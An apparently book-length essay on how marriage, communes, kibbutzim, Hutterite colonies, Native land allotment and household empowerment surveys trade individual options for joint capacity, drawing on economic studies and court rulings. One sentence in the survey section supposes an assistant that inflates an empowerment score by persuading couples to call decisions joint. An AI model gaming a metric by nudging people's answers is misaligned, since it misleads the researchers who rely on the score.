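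The women among them were about 1 percentage point more likely to have worked in the previous year, and worked 0.8 to 0.9 more hours per week. The men worked less. This difference is the most persuasive part of the study, because being poorer should lead both spouses to work more. The pattern disappeared among renters and childless couples, and reversed when the wife earned more than her husband. Time-use data suggest that the women's extra hours of work replaced housework and child care rather than leisure. Couples also had fewer children and divorced more where houses had been expensive.

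A booming local economy could raise both house prices and women's job prospects. To address this, Lafortune and Low repeated the analysis using house prices predicted from national trends and each state's past volatility. The main pattern held, though the estimates were less precise, and the predictor is a little weaker than economists usually want for this method.

Stevenson's figures on home ownership fit the idea that a house works as security only if both spouses can count on a share of it. Unilateral divorce had no clear effect overall, but ownership among newlyweds rose by 2.6 points in community property states and fell by 4.6 points in title states. (Only four title states changed their law, so the second figure deserves little weight.)

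In the worked examples, leaving was equally hard for both partners. A house can make leaving harder for the husband, who would leave with less, and easier for the wife, who would leave with more. In principle, a commitment can therefore make the partner who might default more reliable while also making it easier for the dependent partner to go. This partly answers Okin's objection that unequal chances of leaving give one spouse the stronger voice. But the house also encourages the wife to give up more of her own earning power, which leaves her relying on the value of one asset.

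Lafortune and Low found that after states introduced unilateral divorce, and later enforced child support for unmarried parents, a person's wealth became a much stronger predictor of whether they married. If commitment increases what couples can do together, richer couples apparently have an advantage because they can commit more strongly.

### What being able to leave protects

Everything so far concerns what couples lose when a promise to stay becomes less reliable. Stevenson and Wolfers looked at people for whom staying was dangerous. They treated 36 states and the District of Columbia as 37 experiments, because each introduced some form of unilateral divorce during the period, and compared them with 14 states whose law didn't change. (They count reforms more broadly than Stevenson does in her study of newlyweds.)

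Their strongest evidence is on suicide among women and comes from death records between 1964 and 1996. Over the twenty years after a reform, the rate was on average 8% to 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about five fewer deaths per million women each year, compared with an average rate of 54. The effect grew over time, reaching 16% to 19% after nineteen years or more. It appeared among women aged 25 to 65 but not among teenagers, who are seldom married. They found no clear effect for men, whose suicide rate is four times as high, but the estimates don't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

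The evidence on domestic violence comes from surveys of 2,102 households in 1976 and 3,874 in 1985. An average of about 12% of couples reported that the husband had used some violence against his wife in the past year. About as many reported violence by the wife, although men's assaults are seven times as likely to cause injuries that need medical treatment. Violence by husbands fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reform states and rose by 2.5 points in the others, so it fell by about a third in the reform states relative to the others.

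This result is less secure than the one on suicide. More than half of the estimated effect comes from the rise in states that didn't change their laws, and the surveys covered only eleven of those states. The first survey also came too late, since 31 states had already changed their law by 1976. The estimate is large and holds up under several changes in the calculation, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of another reform.

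Stevenson and Wolfers also found that about 10% fewer women were killed by husbands or other people close to them. But they warn that the decline may have started before the reforms, and it isn't statistically significant when they compare it with the trend in other killings. The estimates for men killed by people close to them were too unstable to interpret.

Adding a separate time trend for each state makes the suicide estimate so imprecise that it is consistent with both the original effect and no effect. Andrew Goodman-Bacon later re-examined the same case in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) to illustrate a flaw in a common version of the method. When states reform in different years, calculating a single average effect also involves comparing late reformers with early ones, as if the early ones were no longer changing.

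Suppose that each year under the new law lowers a state's suicide rate by 1 per million. One state reforms in 1970 and another in 1980. Between 1979 and 1984, the early state's rate falls by 5, but the late state's falls by only 4 because its first full year under the new law ends in 1981. Comparing the two makes the late state's reform appear to raise suicide by 1 per million, even though the law reduced suicide in both states. Goodman-Bacon showed that comparisons of this kind pulled the single estimate for female suicide towards zero, which suggests that it understates the decline. Stevenson and Wolfers's main results are less exposed to this problem because they come from separate estimates for different numbers of years after the reform. The re-analysis can't establish whether the reforming states would have followed the same path as the others without the reform, which remains the main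 reason for doubt.

If the violence results are roughly right, most of the benefit went to women who did not divorce. More than one couple in ten reported some violence, but the reforms reduced the married share of the population by only 1% or 2% over the next decade. Divorces on that scale couldn't account for a fall of a third in violence. Some husbands must have changed their behaviour because their wives could now leave, or people must have chosen their partners better. The effect on suicide grew slowly, as we would expect if better matches were part of the explanation, because they take time to become a large share of all marriages.

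A count of options captures almost none of this, because leaving counts the same whether a woman's husband is kind or violent. The couple's joint capacity couldn't explain why she was safer either, because it doesn't show which partner is deciding. Goal-attainment power could do better if physical safety were on the list of goals, because her chance of attaining it would rise when her husband had reason to fear that she would leave. But the evidence doesn't establish how to weigh a percentage point of safety against a percentage point of couples who support a student, so anyone who combines the two in one score has to choose their relative weights.

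### Tied movers and tied stayers

The decision to live together limits where people live most directly, and it doesn't depend on divorce law. Two unattached people who can each choose among four towns have 16 combinations between them, or 4 bits, while a couple who insist on living together have four, or 2 bits. As with the family's holiday destinations, the couple's own score falls as well as each partner's.

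In *Family Migration Decisions* (1978), the economist Jacob Mincer described a family as moving if its members' gains and losses add up to more than zero. Suppose a move would raise a husband's earnings by 20 and lower his wife's by 8. The family gains 12, so it moves, although she would have stayed if she were single. Mincer called such a spouse a tied mover. If another move would raise her earnings by 10 and lower his by 15, the family would lose 5, so it stays, and she is a tied stayer. Either spouse can be tied in either way. Mincer argued that as more wives took jobs, more couples would face such conflicts, and that couples would move less and separate more.

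Neither kind of tie shows by itself that either partner has been treated unfairly. The tied mover may share in her husband's higher earnings and end up better off than before. Lafortune and Low mention moving for one partner's career as a possible source of value in marriage, because one partner can give up some earning power for the other. But she gains only if he keeps sharing. Her own earnings have fallen by 8, so her outside option is worse than before the move, and he could later use this against her. Putting a spouse through medical school carries the same risk. Stevenson's study of newlyweds did not cover moves, so it doesn't show whether couples became less willing to move for one partner's career once divorce was easier.

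Mincer's rule counts every dollar equally, whoever earns it. *Moving to Opportunity, Together* (Jayachandran et al., 2024) tests whether couples do the same, using administrative records from Germany and Sweden. In both countries, men's earnings rose more than women's after couples moved to a different labour market. This alone doesn't show that couples put the man first. A husband with the higher salary usually has more to gain or lose from a move, and in that case even an impartial couple would favour his job.

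They therefore looked at mass layoffs, in which people lose their jobs for reasons that have little to do with their own plans. Couples were more likely to move after the man was laid off than after the woman was. Finally, they built a model in which a household may give a woman's earnings less weight than a man's, and tested it on couples whose partners had similar potential earnings. Equal weighting should favour neither partner in these couples, but the results fitted households that gave more weight to the man's earnings.

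Such a weighting can make the couple poorer. Suppose a move would add 10 to the husband's earnings and take 12 from the wife's. A couple who counted both equally would stay. If they counted each unit of her earnings as 0.7, her loss would count as 8.4, and they would move even though their total income would fall by 2. We can't conclude from this that the husband makes the decisions, because the wife may share the view that his career comes first. Jayachandran and colleagues interpret the pattern as the influence of gender norms.

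Defenders of measuring couples need to take this into account, because they tend to assume that a couple will use its combined power for whatever it could do together. A couple with a strong norm about whose job matters has the same four towns to choose from as a couple without one, so their joint capacity is the same 2 bits. But if the husband's job always decides the matter, the choice depends only on his prospects. Earnings records can show which partner did better after a move, but they can't show how many other towns the couple could have chosen, or whether the wife could have persuaded her husband to live in any of them.

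## Histories of communities that hold property in common

Some communities own all their members' property and give a departing member little or nothing, whereas a spouse who leaves a marriage can usually take some of the couple's property. Other communities let members use land but not sell it to outsiders. Such rules limit what each member can do in order to protect what the members can do together, and their history can help show whether the limits are worthwhile. Nobody has computed empowerment for these communities. The evidence is about who left, how long communities lasted, what happened to their land, and how judges decided disputes between members.

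### Equal shares on the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members traditionally owned everything in common. Young socialists, mostly from eastern Europe, founded the first one, Degania, in 1910. Abramitzky (2011), in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off*, counts 268 kibbutzim with 120,000 members in total, an average of about 440 each. For most of the kibbutzim's history, members paid all their earnings into a common fund and received equal shares, whatever their work was worth.

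Holding property in common gave kibbutz members valuable insurance. In the early years, malaria could keep as many as half of a kibbutz's workers off work on a given day, but those who were sick still received food. Kibbutzim also had more swimming pools, tennis courts and cultural centres than most other places.

Members gave up individual options in return. A young woman on a kibbutz couldn't save money, and she couldn't inherit any because her parents had none. For many years kibbutzim discouraged members from taking the high-school diploma and didn't let them go to college. By the 1970s they let members study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which a member could have practised anywhere. Members could leave at any time but took only their skills and a modest payment, so leaving had a price, in the terms of the worked examples.

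Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, uses a simple model to explain why a community that shares equally would want leaving to be expensive. People join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and each hands over the same amount of wealth, K. Later, half of them turn out to have a high income, θ_H, and half a low one, θ_L. High earners leave if they would do better outside. The community can keep everyone and still pay them all the same only if

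K ≥ (θ_H − θ_L) / 2

Suppose high earners make 140 and low earners make 60. Sharing income equally gives everyone 100, so the high earners will leave unless the common wealth adds at least 40 per member. If it adds only 20, the best the community can do is pay high earners 140, just enough to keep them, and low earners 100.

This works only because members who leave take nothing with them. Abramitzky doesn't model a community whose members can take their K when they leave, but the same reasoning applies. A high earner would then need 140 plus K to stay, which would leave a low earner with 60 plus K, the same as he would have had alone.

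| Wealth each member hands over | High and low earner, if leavers get nothing | High and low earner, if leavers take their share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 and 60 | 140 and 60 |
| 20 | 140 and 100 | 160 and 80 |
| 40 | 140 and 140 | 180 and 100 |

In the model, a full right to take one's share away destroys all of the insurance, and a partial refund destroys part of it. Cautious young people would accept the stricter rule. With wealth of 40, they swap an even chance of 180 or 100 for a guaranteed 140. This defence works best for the founders, who chose the arrangement. Their children were born into it and would lose just as much by leaving.

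The pattern of who left kibbutzim fits the model fairly well. Abramitzky followed a sample of 1,577 people living on kibbutzim in 1983, and 343 of them, about 22%, had left by 1995, a period when all kibbutzim still shared equally. Members with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than others. Members in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. Educated people also tend to leave other rural areas for the city, but Abramitzky found this tendency stronger on kibbutzim, even though fewer kibbutz members left overall.

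### When the common wealth fell

In 1985 the Israeli government raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge their houses and factories, and they now had debts they couldn't repay. Until then kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended the guarantee, so each had to rely on its own assets. How badly a kibbutz suffered depended largely on when it had borrowed, so Abramitzky treats the resulting differences in wealth as mostly luck. If they weren't, we couldn't tell whether wealth holds a community together or whether well-run communities simply get rich.

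Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim and found that the richer ones stayed more equal. An increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the chance of keeping full equal sharing from 13.6% to 25.8%. While every kibbutz still shared equally, those with a credit rating one step higher had an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements also raised the chance of keeping equal sharing, from 13.5% to 23%. Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in equality and ideology alone for 6%, which leaves most of it unexplained. Abramitzky measured wealth after the crisis, so some kibbutzim may have looked rich partly because their best earners had stayed.

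By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most kibbutzim had adopted a "safety net", under which members keep some of their earnings and share the rest. According to *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022), this change needed 75% of the votes at a meeting attended by at least two-thirds of the members. A government registrar also had to approve the change, and checked that it provided for weaker members.

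They then compared kibbutzim that reformed early with those that reformed late, using about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim. After the reform, members reported higher living standards and a better work ethic. Support for unequal pay rose, even among older and less educated members, who might have expected to lose from it. Support for looking after weak members rose too. Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev (2024), in *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment*, also found a large increase in young people's chance of earning a bachelor's degree once education led to higher pay.

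While equal sharing lasted, individual and group options seem to have moved in opposite directions, at least for the most productive members. The rules that made it costly for them to leave also kept their earnings available to insure everyone else. The reforms are harder to classify. Members could keep more of what they earned, and if living standards rose as they reported, the kibbutz may also have been able to do more. High earners presumably gained most, while low earners lost the promise of an equal share but kept some protection. A 2005 survey suggests that the reforms may also have weakened social and cultural life. Members of the more equal kibbutzim rated the social atmosphere and cultural life higher than members of the less equal ones did, though they rated the work ethic lower.

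None of this shows that 440 people picked at random would do well by pooling their property. Kibbutzim chose their members carefully. Applicants lived there on trial for a year or two before the members voted, and The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth*, a review of Abramitzky's book on the subject, points out that kibbutzim excluded Israeli Jews who were unskilled or not Ashkenazi (of central and eastern European descent). A score for the members leaves out everyone they turned away, which is a practical example of the boundary problem. Kibbutzim also had government support for decades. And the surveys reached only people who had stayed, so they can't show how those who left fared or what they thought.

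### Which communes lasted

Wealth helped keep a kibbutz going, but so did social pressure. In a group as small as Degania, disapproval could motivate people to work, just as a wage could. A veteran of the kibbutz remembered how the members dealt with a man who shirked. Nobody said a word to him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was so uncomfortable that he packed up and left in the morning.

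Other communes tested people's commitment with demanding rules. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, rituals and taboos that are a nuisance to keep put off people who only want the benefits of belonging, so those who remain can trust one another more. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes by recording the constraints and rituals each imposed. The more demanding religious communes lasted longer than the less demanding ones, but demanding rules made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

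This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sacrifice itself produces cooperation. If giving up coffee keeps out less committed people, it should do so in socialist communes as well as Shaker ones. Perhaps people accept hardship more willingly when they believe God requires it, or perhaps the religious communes had something else in common that helped them last. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A commune whose members are already devoted can ask a lot of them, and one that survives for fifty years has more time to add rules and leave a record of them.

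Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other differences. A commune's population, how long it had already lasted and whether it owned its land did matter. This doesn't contradict Sosis and Bressler, because the study tested whether communes were religious, not how much they demanded of members. The result for land fits Abramitzky's account, in which common property gives members a reason to stay. But communes that own their land may also survive longer because they had the money to buy it and have no landlord to evict them.

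A demanding rule immediately takes options away from every member, and the group may gain assurance in exchange. Neither study recorded what the members could do together, so we can't say whether the exchange was worthwhile. Survival is a poor substitute for that information, because a commune that lasts for generations would count as a success whether its members stayed because they were flourishing or because they couldn't afford to leave.

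### Leaving a Hutterite colony with nothing

The Hutterites have lasted longer than almost any other communal group. They are Anabaptist Christians who farm in colonies, mostly on the North American prairies, and hold property in common as a religious duty. In the 1960s a colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had taken up the teachings of another church. The men sued for a share of the colony property they had helped build up.

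In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The majority held that only members of the Hutterite church could belong to the colony. The men had accepted articles under which all property belonged to the colony, and anyone who left or was expelled had no claim to it. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church can't make rules that deprive its members of that freedom. In his view, a man was hardly free to change his faith if he would lose everything he had worked for by doing so.

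Later judges took the same view of the property. Canada's tax authorities had tried to tax Hutterites as though each had earned an equal share of the colony's profits. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal held that members owed tax only on the value of their keep. According to the French text published by the Commissariat à la magistrature fédérale, members had no right to the profits, individually or collectively, because the profits went to trustees for the purposes of the trust. So it isn't obvious that the colony's wealth should count towards what its members can do together. Assigning the colony a joint capacity would credit all its members with a choice that the trustees may be making, just as it credited a couple with a plan that only one of them had written.

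The courts have also protected members by requiring Hutterite colonies to follow a fair procedure before expelling them. In a later dispute, over a man's expulsion from the Lakeside colony, a judge cited *Hofer v. Hofer* for the rule that people whose membership has validly ended must also give up their homes there. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* reproduces the passage. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the expulsion because the colony hadn't given the man proper notice, so his membership hadn't validly ended. A Hutterite who is validly expelled still has no right to keep any property.

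The Lakeside judgment also describes how a member can end up leaving without wanting to. The usual punishment among Hutterites is shunning, which ranges from eating and worshipping alone to complete avoidance. If a member won't accept his punishment, the church treats him as having removed himself. A score that counts leaving as one of a person's options would look odd here, since the men in *Hofer v. Hofer* had not asked to go and wanted to stay while holding different beliefs.

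Kukathas would call members free to go even if they had to leave without assets, while Okin would ask what they were supposed to live on. A count of options at least shows how much the lack of assets matters. Suppose a man of fifty could take up any of 8 lives outside if he had his share of the farm, but only 2 without it. Including his current life, he has 9 possible outcomes (3.17 bits) with the share and 3 (1.58 bits) without. A man of twenty who can still learn a trade would lose less, so the right to leave without assets is worth least to the people who have given the colony the most years.

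The ruling set the men's options directly against the colony's, because the colony kept every acre they didn't get. The members who stayed gained, and so did whoever managed the property. But this shows only how the court divided a fixed amount of property. A lawsuit can't test the stronger claim that Hutterites can do more together because leavers get nothing, though Abramitzky's model gives a reason to believe it. Nor can a lawsuit show how many other members would have left if they could have taken something with them, since people who can't afford to leave rarely go to court.

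A rule can also give leavers part of a full share. Kibbutzim, for example, paid them a modest amount. A colony could pay them for the years they had worked and spread the payments out, so that several departures at once wouldn't force it to sell land. In Abramitzky's model, this would reduce equality in the colony but not eliminate it.

### Dividing up the reservations

The United States government broke up land that Native nations held in common and gave members plots that many of them could eventually sell. ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands* describes the earlier rules, under which the whole nation held the land and local groups had rights to use it. The groups could trade or sell those rights to other members but not to outsiders. In the 1830s, when the United States was pressing Native nations to give up territory, the Creek and Cherokee made it illegal for village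 leaders to sell land without the consent of the national council. Tribal authorities executed some prominent men who broke the rule.

The allotment policy began with the Dawes Act of 1887. The government assigned plots, often of 160 acres, to individual households and at first held each plot in trust, so that the household could use it but not sell it. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) explains that the policy aimed at assimilation and that a household could get full title after a set period by proving itself "competent". Full title brought the right to sell and the duty to pay property tax.

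By the usual estimates, Native landholding fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. About 60 million of the 90 million acres lost was land that tribes ceded, often under pressure, or that the government declared "surplus" after households received their plots and then opened to settlers. Households did not choose to sell this land, so most of the loss does not show what happens when members can sell common land piece by piece.

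Individual owners lost roughly 27 million acres more. That figure includes land sold willingly at a fair price, land that buyers got by cheating the owners, and land lost because the owners couldn't pay the tax. Officials sometimes issued full title to owners who hadn't applied for it, particularly between 1917 and 1920, and those owners then owed tax on the land. The total doesn't separate these cases, so we can't tell from it how much land owners freely chose to give up.

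Suppose a nation of ten households holds 25 plots and can farm, graze or hunt on each. Its joint capacity is 25 × log₂ 3, or about 39.6 bits. If the government takes 15 plots as surplus, leaving one per household, joint capacity drops to 15.8 bits. If each household may also sell its plot, it has four options instead of three, and the joint capacity of the ten rises to 20 bits. If five households then sell to outsiders, the nation has five plots and a joint capacity of 10 bits.

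The seizure did the most damage in this example, and it had nothing to do with members' freedom. The right to sell raised every household's score and the nation's, as the no-gain argument requires, because dropping a prohibition can't lower joint capacity. The nation lost 10 bits only when households later used that right, so a calculation made on the day they received it would have shown only a gain. This delayed loss is a fair argument for the old rule against selling to outsiders. But the government imposed the plots, the titles and much of the pressure to sell, so the episode can't show what would have happened if a nation had decided for itself to let its members sell.

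The settlers and speculators who bought the land cheaply gained. Some sellers may have gained too, but a family that sold to pay a debt received a single payment and no longer had its land.

Keeping plots off the market did not work well either. When the policy stopped in 1934, land that was still in trust stayed in trust indefinitely. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) used satellite images to compare these plots with immediately neighbouring ones that had full title. The plots with full title were more likely to be in use, by 13% on one measure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property Rights, Land Use and Economic Development* (2023) reports effects up to eight decades later. Comparing neighbouring plots is a good way to rule out differences in soil and climate, but less so for differences between the families, since officials gave full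 title to the ones they judged competent.

One explanation is that a bank won't lend against land it could never sell. Another is inheritance. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019), in *The Costs of ‘Tenancy in Common’*, explain that the heirs to a plot in trust share the rent, but must agree almost unanimously before anyone can sell the plot or change its use. If every owner leaves three heirs, the plot has 27 owners after three generations. If each has a 95% chance of accepting a sensible plan, independently of the others, the chance that all 27 accept it is only 25%. A generation later there are 81 owners, and the chance is under 2%. The problem also exists outside reservations. VoxEU's *The burden of non-transferable property rights* cites a 1980 estimate that half of all Black-owned land in the rural South had passed to heirs jointly in a similar way.

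A measure of joint capacity would miss this problem, because if the 27 heirs could coordinate perfectly, they could put the land to any use that a single owner with the same restrictions could. In practice, each heir can block a plan and none can carry one out. Here a limit on what individuals could do seems to have reduced, rather than increased, what they could do together.

Still, more use of the land may not mean more options for Native people. Many of the plots with full title passed to outsiders, and satellite images don't show who owns the wheat. Trust status also protected the land from tax sales, so some families still have their plots only because nobody could sell them. And the study compares two kinds of plot that both came out of allotment, so it can't show how either would compare with land a nation still managed as a whole. Its evidence counts against dividing a plot among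 ever more heirs who can't easily trade their shares. Under the rules ICT describes, the land stayed with the nation, but members could trade with one another for the right to use it.

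## Household surveys: joint decisions and who belongs

Development researchers use household surveys to try to learn what satellite images and earnings records can't show, such as who owns the wheat or whether a wife had any say in a move. These surveys score each person's power within the household, so researchers have had to decide how to score a decision that two people make together.

*The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013) measures "empowerment", but not in the sense of channel capacity. It starts from the economist Naila Kabeer's definition, in which people become empowered when they gain the ability to make important choices about their lives, especially choices they could not make before. In practice, the survey measures a person's say over decisions and resources. If a trader brings eight new kinds of seed to a village, a woman who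 already chooses her own crops gains options, but her survey score stays the same because the questions cover who chooses, not how many options there are.

### Eight out of ten

The index began in 2012 as a way for the United States government to track its farming aid. Interviewers question the main woman and the main man in each household about farming decisions, property, income, leadership and time. Aid projects later wanted a version that could detect changes within a few years. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019) published a version with twelve indicators in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, and Seymour, Faas and colleagues (2023) cut it to ten in *A Multi-Country Validation and Sensitivity Analysis*. A person is rated adequate or inadequate on each indicator, all ten have equal weight, and anyone adequate on at least eight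 is considered empowered.

The table scores an invented couple, with the thresholds slightly simplified.

| Indicator | What counts as adequate | Wife | Husband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in income | Uses income according to their own values, not from fear or to avoid blame | Yes | No |
| Self-efficacy | Agrees, on average, with four statements of confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Attitudes to violence | Rejects all five suggested reasons for a husband to hit his wife | Yes | No |
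| Livelihood decisions | For every activity, decides alone, decides jointly with some input, or could decide if they wanted to | Yes, jointly | Yes |
| Land and other assets | Owns land or three other kinds of asset, alone or jointly | Yes, jointly | Yes |
| Financial services | Has an account, a say over borrowing, or could have borrowed | Yes, jointly | Yes |
| Control over income | Has some input into how to use the income from every activity | Yes, jointly | Yes |
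| Work balance | Works less than 10.5 hours a day | No | Yes |
| Visiting important places | Goes weekly to two places such as a market and a relative's house, or monthly to a clinic or public meeting | No | Yes |
| Group membership | Is active in at least one group | Yes | No |
| Total | | 8 | 7 |

She passes and he doesn't. The household also achieves "gender parity", which requires that the woman either passes or scores at least as high as the man. If she had scored 5, the household would have lacked parity, with a gap of (7 − 5)/7, or 29% of his score. Across a sample, the parity figure is 1 minus the product of the share of households without parity and the average gap in those households. This figure makes up a tenth of the final index, and the women's own scores make up the rest. The index doesn't score the couple as a unit.

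Malapit and colleagues used data from aid projects in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mali, where 16% of women and 43% of men passed the twelve-indicator version. In households with both a man and a woman, the man scored higher in 72% and lower in 16%. The projects had chosen to work with these people, so the figures don't apply to whole countries.

The percentages also depend heavily on the thresholds. When Seymour and colleagues scored people in six projects, 23% of women passed the ten-indicator version, while 57% passed an older, shorter version with easier thresholds. The weights mattered too. With equal weights, the projects appeared to narrow the gap between spouses, but the narrowing was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave less weight to indicators that overlapped with others.

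### Full marks for deciding together

Four of the ten indicators accept joint power and count it as much as power a person holds alone. Malapit and colleagues adopted this rule after interviewing the people they wanted to score. In Bangladesh, both women and men said it was not good for a woman to decide things independently. In Ghana, women said privately that they wanted more say but not the whole decision, in case something went wrong.

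This rule largely removes the penalty for commitment. Suppose a woman who runs a farm alone marries a man and they make every decision together. Her option count may fall, since he can refuse plans she could once have carried out, but her survey score for decisions stays at the maximum. This is because the researchers decided that a person loses nothing by sharing a decision, not because they found that the couple could do more together. Many of their respondents would agree that nothing is lost, but an empowerment calculation can show a loss.

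The rule also counts joint decisions twice. The spouses' scores include one credit in total if the husband alone decides what to plant, but two if they decide together, just as the four people who moved one piano each got full credit for it. This double counting does little harm here because nobody is using the total to measure what the household can do. But an assistant that tried to maximise the total could raise it just by persuading couples to describe more of their decisions as joint.

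Women who live without men can have the opposite advantage. Malapit and colleagues acknowledge that households with only female decision-makers are more likely to pass "by default", because there is no man to make the decisions instead. A widow who makes all the decisions on a failing farm can therefore score higher than a wife whose husband runs a thriving one.

The index also credits people who take no part in a decision but feel that they could if they wanted to. So a wife who could help decide about the cattle but leaves it to her husband for lack of interest scores no lower than one who takes part. This is the closest the index comes to channel capacity, which likewise counts the seven places a man could go after work even if he always goes home.

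### What the index leaves out of the group

Group membership is now the only indicator of what people do collectively, and it records only whether a woman is active in some group. Belonging to a sickness fund that can pay a hospital bill counts the same as belonging to one whose committee has spent the money on a meeting house. The twelve-indicator version had a separate mark for belonging to an influential group. Seymour and colleagues dropped it because anyone who earned it also earned the mark for membership, so joining one group could count twice.

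They considered giving equal weight to the three kinds of power that the index covers (a person's confidence and values, her ability to act, and her ability to act with others). Group membership would then have made up a third of the score, so a woman who belonged to no group could have scored at most 67% and could never have passed. The index instead weights ten indicators equally, which makes group membership worth a tenth. Neither weight is based on measuring what groups enable women to do, which is the subject of the debate over collective capabilities.

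A third indicator came closer to measuring a couple's ability to work together. It covered whether the respondent and another adult in the household, usually the spouse, respected each other, whether she trusted the other to act in her interest, and whether she could comfortably disagree. Women had told researchers that harmony with husbands and in-laws let them travel, attend meetings and earn money. But in Bangladesh people often took "respect" to mean honour and "trust" to mean that the other person was reliable. Scores also varied with whether the other person was a husband, a sibling or a mother-in-law, and women who were the only adult at home couldn't answer. Seymour and colleagues had good reasons to drop the indicator, but the worked examples of marriage require information about reliability, and the revised score no longer includes a question about it.

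### What people mean by "joint"

Acosta and colleagues (2020), in *What does it Mean to Make a ‘Joint’ Decision?*, tested how much can be inferred when spouses call a decision joint. They used a survey from Nwoya, a farming district in northern Uganda, that had interviewed the spouses in 474 married couples separately but at the same time. The questions covered three spending decisions, such as the food budget, and three farming practices, such as the choice of seed. Women described decisions as joint more often than men did, and men more often said they had decided alone.

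The researchers then went to the village of Lodi, where they held discussions with 16 couples, played a decision-making game with them and observed daily life. Some of the "joint" decisions had involved no conversation. In others, the couple talked and the husband took his wife's ideas into account, but he had the final say. A wife can therefore report a joint decision without having influenced it. Lodi is only one village in a strongly patriarchal district, so we can't infer how common either pattern is elsewhere.

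These patterns differ sharply when empowerment is measured in bits. Suppose a couple can plant maize or beans. If the husband follows his wife's suggestion three times in four, whichever crop she suggests, she has about 0.19 bits of empowerment over the choice. If he never listens but happens to want the same crop as she does three times in four, she has none. In both cases the wife gets the crop she wants equally often, and she might call the decision joint.

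The answer can also change the invented couple's result. Suppose the wife says "jointly" because her husband tells her what he has decided, and she answers a follow-up question by saying that she has no input and doesn't feel she could have any. She then loses the marks for livelihood decisions and control over income. Her score falls from 8 to 6, she no longer passes, and the household goes from parity to a gap of 14%, though nothing about the marriage has changed. The index's survey includes a question about how much input a person has, which is an improvement on surveys that stop at "joint", but women with the same amount of input may describe it differently, one as "some" and another as "none".

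Other researchers have tried to establish what "joint" means. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which helped create the index, has a survey module that describes an imaginary couple making large purchases and asks people to judge who holds the power. IFPRI's *Unpacking joint decision making* explains that the usual choice of "wife, husband, joint" may be too crude to record how much power each spouse has. A study in rural Senegal, described in CGIAR's *Using vignettes to understand decision-making processes within households*, used short stories about couples to find out how dairy farmers explained why a particular person decides in their own households. A husband may choose the cattle feed because he knows the herd best or because custom entitles him to. An ordinary survey would record the same answer for both, though his wife might easily take over in one case but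 not the other.

### Do people feel freer deciding alone?

If joint decisions often hide one person's control, perhaps a decision made alone should score higher. In *Context and measurement*, Seymour and Peterman (2018) looked for evidence of this in Bangladesh and Ghana by comparing people who said they decided alone with people who said they decided jointly. They used the Relative Autonomy Index, a psychological scale on which people score high if they act on their own values and low if they act from fear of punishment or disapproval.

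The working-paper version, *Understanding the measurement of women's autonomy* (2017), found no general answer. The link between deciding alone and feeling autonomous differed between men and women, and it varied with the type of decision and whether the spouses agreed about who made it. The results don't support a rule that always gives sole decisions more credit, and they offer little evidence for one that treats sole and joint decisions as equal everywhere. A comparison like this also can't show which way the influence runs, since people who already feel in control may be more willing to decide alone.

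The scale also measures motives, which an option count leaves out. It should give different scores to a woman who consults her husband because she values his opinion and one who consults him because she is afraid of him, even if both have the same options.

### Two answers to the same question

Spouses often give researchers incompatible accounts of who made a decision. According to Acosta and colleagues, earlier studies found that they disagreed in 34% to 57% of cases in Ecuador, 38% to 55% in Bangladesh and 29% to 40% in Tanzania, depending on the decision. Random answers would also produce disagreement. If 60% of wives and 40% of husbands said "joint" at random, they would disagree 52% of the time. We can't compare the Bangladeshi figures with this benchmark without knowing how common each answer was, but they are high enough to make one spouse's answer doubtful evidence of who made a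 particular decision.

*He Says, She Says* (Ambler, Doss and colleagues, 2021) found "substantial and systematic" disagreement between spouses in Bangladesh, and carelessness alone doesn't explain it. The paper's explanation, which CGIAR's *Making sense of why spouses disagree in household surveys* summarises, is that one spouse may not know everything the other does. If a wife owns some chickens or makes a loan without telling her husband, their answers will differ even though both are honest, and hers will be correct.

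Acosta and colleagues review other explanations for why spouses' answers differ. In Nicaragua, the husband's presence in the room affected how often women said that decisions were joint. Spouses may also have different occasions in mind when a question doesn't specify one. In rural Tanzania and in a study of five Asian countries, husbands tended to credit their wives with more authority than the wives claimed, so an analyst can't correct the answers by always reducing the power the husband claims.

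### Who eats from the same pot

An interviewer has to establish who is in the household before asking who decides. For simplicity, the empowerment index scores one woman and one man per household, so a grandmother who controls the grain store may have no score. Alkire and colleagues also avoided asking who heads the household, because the answer depends on assumptions about what a head is, and instead classified households by whether they contained adult men, adult women or both.

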